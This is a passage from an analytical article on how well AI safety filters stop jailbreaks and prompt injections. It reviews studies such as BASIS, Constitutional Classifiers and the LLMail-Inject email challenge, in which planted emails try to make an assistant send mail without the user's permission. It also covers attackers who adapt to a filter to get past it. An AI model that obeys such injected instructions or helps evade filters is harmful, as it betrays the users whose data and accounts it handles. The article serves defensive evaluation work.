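The claim about "at least one" filter is weaker than it sounds because one of the six filters, the 2024 version of Prompt Guard, flagged all the harmless prompts as well as nearly all the jailbreaks. Without that filter, the claim depends largely on o3, which cost about one US cent per prompt and took about seven seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard.

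A developer also doesn't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack. Running all of them and blocking whatever any one flags would add up their false alarms. The other five filters flagged 5%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 14% of the harmless prompts. If their errors were independent, the combined false-positive rate would be:

1 − 0.95 · 0.94 · 0.94 · 0.88 · 0.86 = 36%

The true figure would probably be lower, since some prompts will trigger several filters, but it can't be below o3's 14%. These harmless prompts are also harder to classify than ordinary traffic. For example, one asks for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

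### Blocking attacks that the model would ignore

A filter that blocks an attack also blocks any useful text around it. If Tom's email contains the "pineapple" instruction, Anna still wants a summary of the email, and a good model might ignore the instruction and write one. In that case, blocking the email adds no protection, and Anna loses the summary.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measured how often filters refuse direct and indirect prompt injections that the model would have ignored anyway. They gave Qwen3-8B the task of judging whether a text was positive or negative and inserted 500 injections. With the weakest system instructions and no filter, the model ignored 322 of them. Five existing detectors would each have refused between 89% and 100% of those 322. With the strongest instructions, the model ignored all 500, so a filter could add no protection, but the same detectors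 would still have refused more than 90%.

BASIS, the detector that the paper proposes, tries to refuse only the injections that would work. It reads the target model's attention before the model starts to answer. For each attention head, one of the many units that calculate attention, it takes this ratio:

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

S_ins is the share of attention on the developer's instructions, and S_data is the share on the text the model has to process. The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the instructions and 20% to the data, ρ is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If an injection shifts 30 percentage points from the instructions to the data, ρ falls to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

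Two linear probes use these ratios. One estimates whether the data contain an injection, and the other estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS refuses the input only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Like Fomin's probes, it needs access to the target model's internals.

With the weakest instructions, BASIS refused 12.4% of the 322 inputs that the model would have handled correctly. The successful injections it missed made up 1.6% of all 500 inputs. On translation, it refused more of the inputs that the models would have handled correctly, an average of 31% across six models. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model asked to reproduce a text faithfully is more likely to act on instructions inside it.

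### Who decides that an attack worked

An attack success rate also depends on how success is judged. For BASIS, fixed rules for each task could determine whether the model had followed an injection. A jailbreak is harder to score because an answer can be vague, incomplete or wrong without being a refusal.

The simplest automatic judges search each response for refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, scored the same 250 responses from Llama-3.1-8B with a judge of this kind and with a language model. The attack success rate was 40.8% with the phrase-matching judge and 18.4% with the language model. The phrase list matched only straight apostrophes, so the phrase-matching judge counted 49 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. It also counted many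 confused answers as successes.

The language model's verdicts, too, depend on how harm is defined. Across seven target models, it found some harmful content in 29.1% of responses but rated only 2.6% as fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman haven't systematically checked these verdicts against human labels.

The defences were scored with the phrase-based judge alone. A keyword filter cut attack success from 50% to 35% on Mistral-7B and from 45% to 25% on Llama-3.1-8B. Each model faced only 20 attack prompts, so the drop on Mistral-7B is a difference of three attacks. The filter flagged none of the harmless prompts, but there were only ten.

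More careful judges can still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful question into smaller questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other.

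JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worse. On the second set, it agreed with the human labels in 85.5% of cases, but only 64.7% of the attacks it counted as successful were. The set contains 330 responses, 73 of them successful jailbreaks. The published rates imply that the judge counted about 85 successes, of which 55 were correct. The measured success rate would be 26% instead of 22%, a fairly small difference because the 18 missed successes partly offset the 30 false ones.

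Mu used the same language model for all the judges that needed one, so most of the differences come from their methods. Each of the two datasets came from a team that had also built one of the judges, which could favour that team's method. JADES did best on both datasets, including the one its team hadn't made.

#### A filter that judges itself

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) shows how a poor choice of judge can obscure what a filter does. Abdulkadir put Mistral-7B behind a wrapper with four optional safety instructions and a classifier that scored each prompt together with the model's answer. If the score reached a threshold, the wrapper replaced the answer with a refusal. He tested all 48 combinations of instructions and filter settings, then showed that an automatic search could find good combinations in about an eighth of the time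 needed to test them all.

Adding the filter alone reduced the jailbreak success rate only from 98% to 90%. But the same classifier also scored the final answers for harm, which makes the 90% figure odd. At the lower threshold of 0.5, the wrapper had already replaced every answer that the classifier rated as likely to be harmful. Most likely, the classifier sometimes gave a refusal a high score because the jailbreak was still in the prompt, so some of the "successful" attacks may be ones that the filter had blocked.

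The same problem could affect the results on harmless prompts, 22% of which counted as harmful after filtering at that threshold. Each dataset also had only 50 prompts. The names of two settings are misleading, because "mild" blocks anything scoring at least 0.5 and so blocks more than "strict", which blocks anything scoring at least 0.8. The study gives stronger evidence that developers can automate the tuning of a wrapper than that this filter provides little protection.

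### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks that people wrote before they encountered the filter. A real attacker can use those attacks and try new ones after each failure. If one attack from a test set succeeds 10% of the time, a skilled attacker can do at least that well. Fixed tests therefore give an upper bound on a system's security against attackers who adapt.

Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. In the worked example, 4% of attacks succeeded. If an attacker made 50 independent attempts at that rate, the probability that at least one would work is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a service may suspend an account after several blocked prompts, but a low success rate per attempt still offers limited protection if one success is enough.

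Xin and colleagues ran a small adaptive test with one family of jailbreaks, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's moderation filter. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time without a filter. With the filter, it succeeded 28.4% of the time when it ignored the filter and 88.3% when it adapted, so the filter's apparent benefit fell from 69 percentage points to nine. Xin and colleagues stress that filters still make attacks require more effort, but the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4.

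Adaptive testing in 2025 defeated twelve published defences, so this weakness wasn't isolated. Several developers now pay people to attack their systems, or give attackers information about the defences.

#### Jailbreaks: Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters trained on artificial examples, which a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content called the "constitution". One filter checks the prompt. The other estimates, after each token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if that likelihood is too high.

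Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and 183 took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a subject area. Participants had ten forbidden questions and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on them in total. None got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the graders required about as much detail as the unprotected model would give, nobody got more than six.

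One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak resulted from an implementation error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. An attacker would benefit as much from such an error as from a weak classifier, so testing the whole system was useful.

The early version refused far too many harmless requests for normal use, so Sharma and colleagues trained improved filters. These raised refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests with jailbreaks held out from training, the system refused over 95% of attempts, up from 14% without the filters. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the early version, so the results don't show that one system both withstood those attacks and kept refusals low. In Anthropic's February 2025 public trial, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

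*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar test of a successor, with eight forbidden questions. The graders first get answers from an unprotected model and list the key information in them. A language model then scores each jailbreak's answers against those lists. This measures how much useful information an attacker gets, which a check for refusals can't do. The count of attack attempts includes only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some participants may have used their access for other purposes.

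Neither paper's attack tests cover prompt injection. The participants typed their own requests for forbidden information, so the results don't show whether the classifiers would stop an instruction in Tom's email.

#### Indirect injections: an email challenge

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) tested a system very similar to Anna's assistant. They invited the public to write emails that would make a simulated assistant send a message without the user's permission. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence failed to detect it, and the model called the mail tool with the right recipient and content. A program can check every condition, so the results don't depend on subjective judges.

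The challenge ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Its 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different prompts. They knew in general how each defence worked, received feedback after each attempt and faced no penalty for failure. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them.

There were five kinds of defence:

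- a method that marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it;
- Prompt Shield, a text classifier from Microsoft;
- a language model acting as a judge;
- TaskTracker, a probe that compares the model's activations before and after it reads outside text;
- all of these together.

The text classifiers detected 60% to 68% of attacks, while the judge detected 99.4% and forced attackers to make five to six times as many attempts. The organisers had tuned the classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless texts in a calibration set. Abdelnabi and colleagues think the classifiers struggled because many attacks resembled ordinary business email.

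In this test, the undetected attacks triggered the mail tool much less often than the detected ones, which helped the defender, as in the third row of the worked example. One likely reason is that participants had to make their emails less direct to avoid detection, which made the model less likely to act on them. Combining the defences also considerably reduced the attacks' success.

The published dataset gives a rough idea of the total effect. About 29,000 different prompts triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of these also got past the defence they faced. These totals mix different models, defences and levels of difficulty, so they don't give a success rate for any one system. Still, 3,000 successes are a lot if each represents an email that could make an assistant send private data.

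When the organisers later tried the collected attacks on other models, 58% succeeded on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 32% on Meta SecAlign, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injections. Success rates on older test sets were below 5%, according to the paper. An attacker who could adapt to each model might do even better, because these attacks were collected on different models.

#### Injections against BASIS

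Qin and colleagues let simulated attackers use the detector's own scores, an unusually strong advantage. In the hardest case, 90% of injections would have succeeded without a defence, and 24% succeeded with BASIS. Ordinary injections in the same setting succeeded 0.6% of the time with BASIS. Three other adaptive attacks failed completely.

The 24% is 12 of 50 attacks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%. The test also used only one model, one task and one set of system instructions. In the hardest case, BASIS still stopped nearly three-quarters of the injections that would otherwise have worked, but a developer relying on its result for ordinary attacks would have expected far fewer failures.
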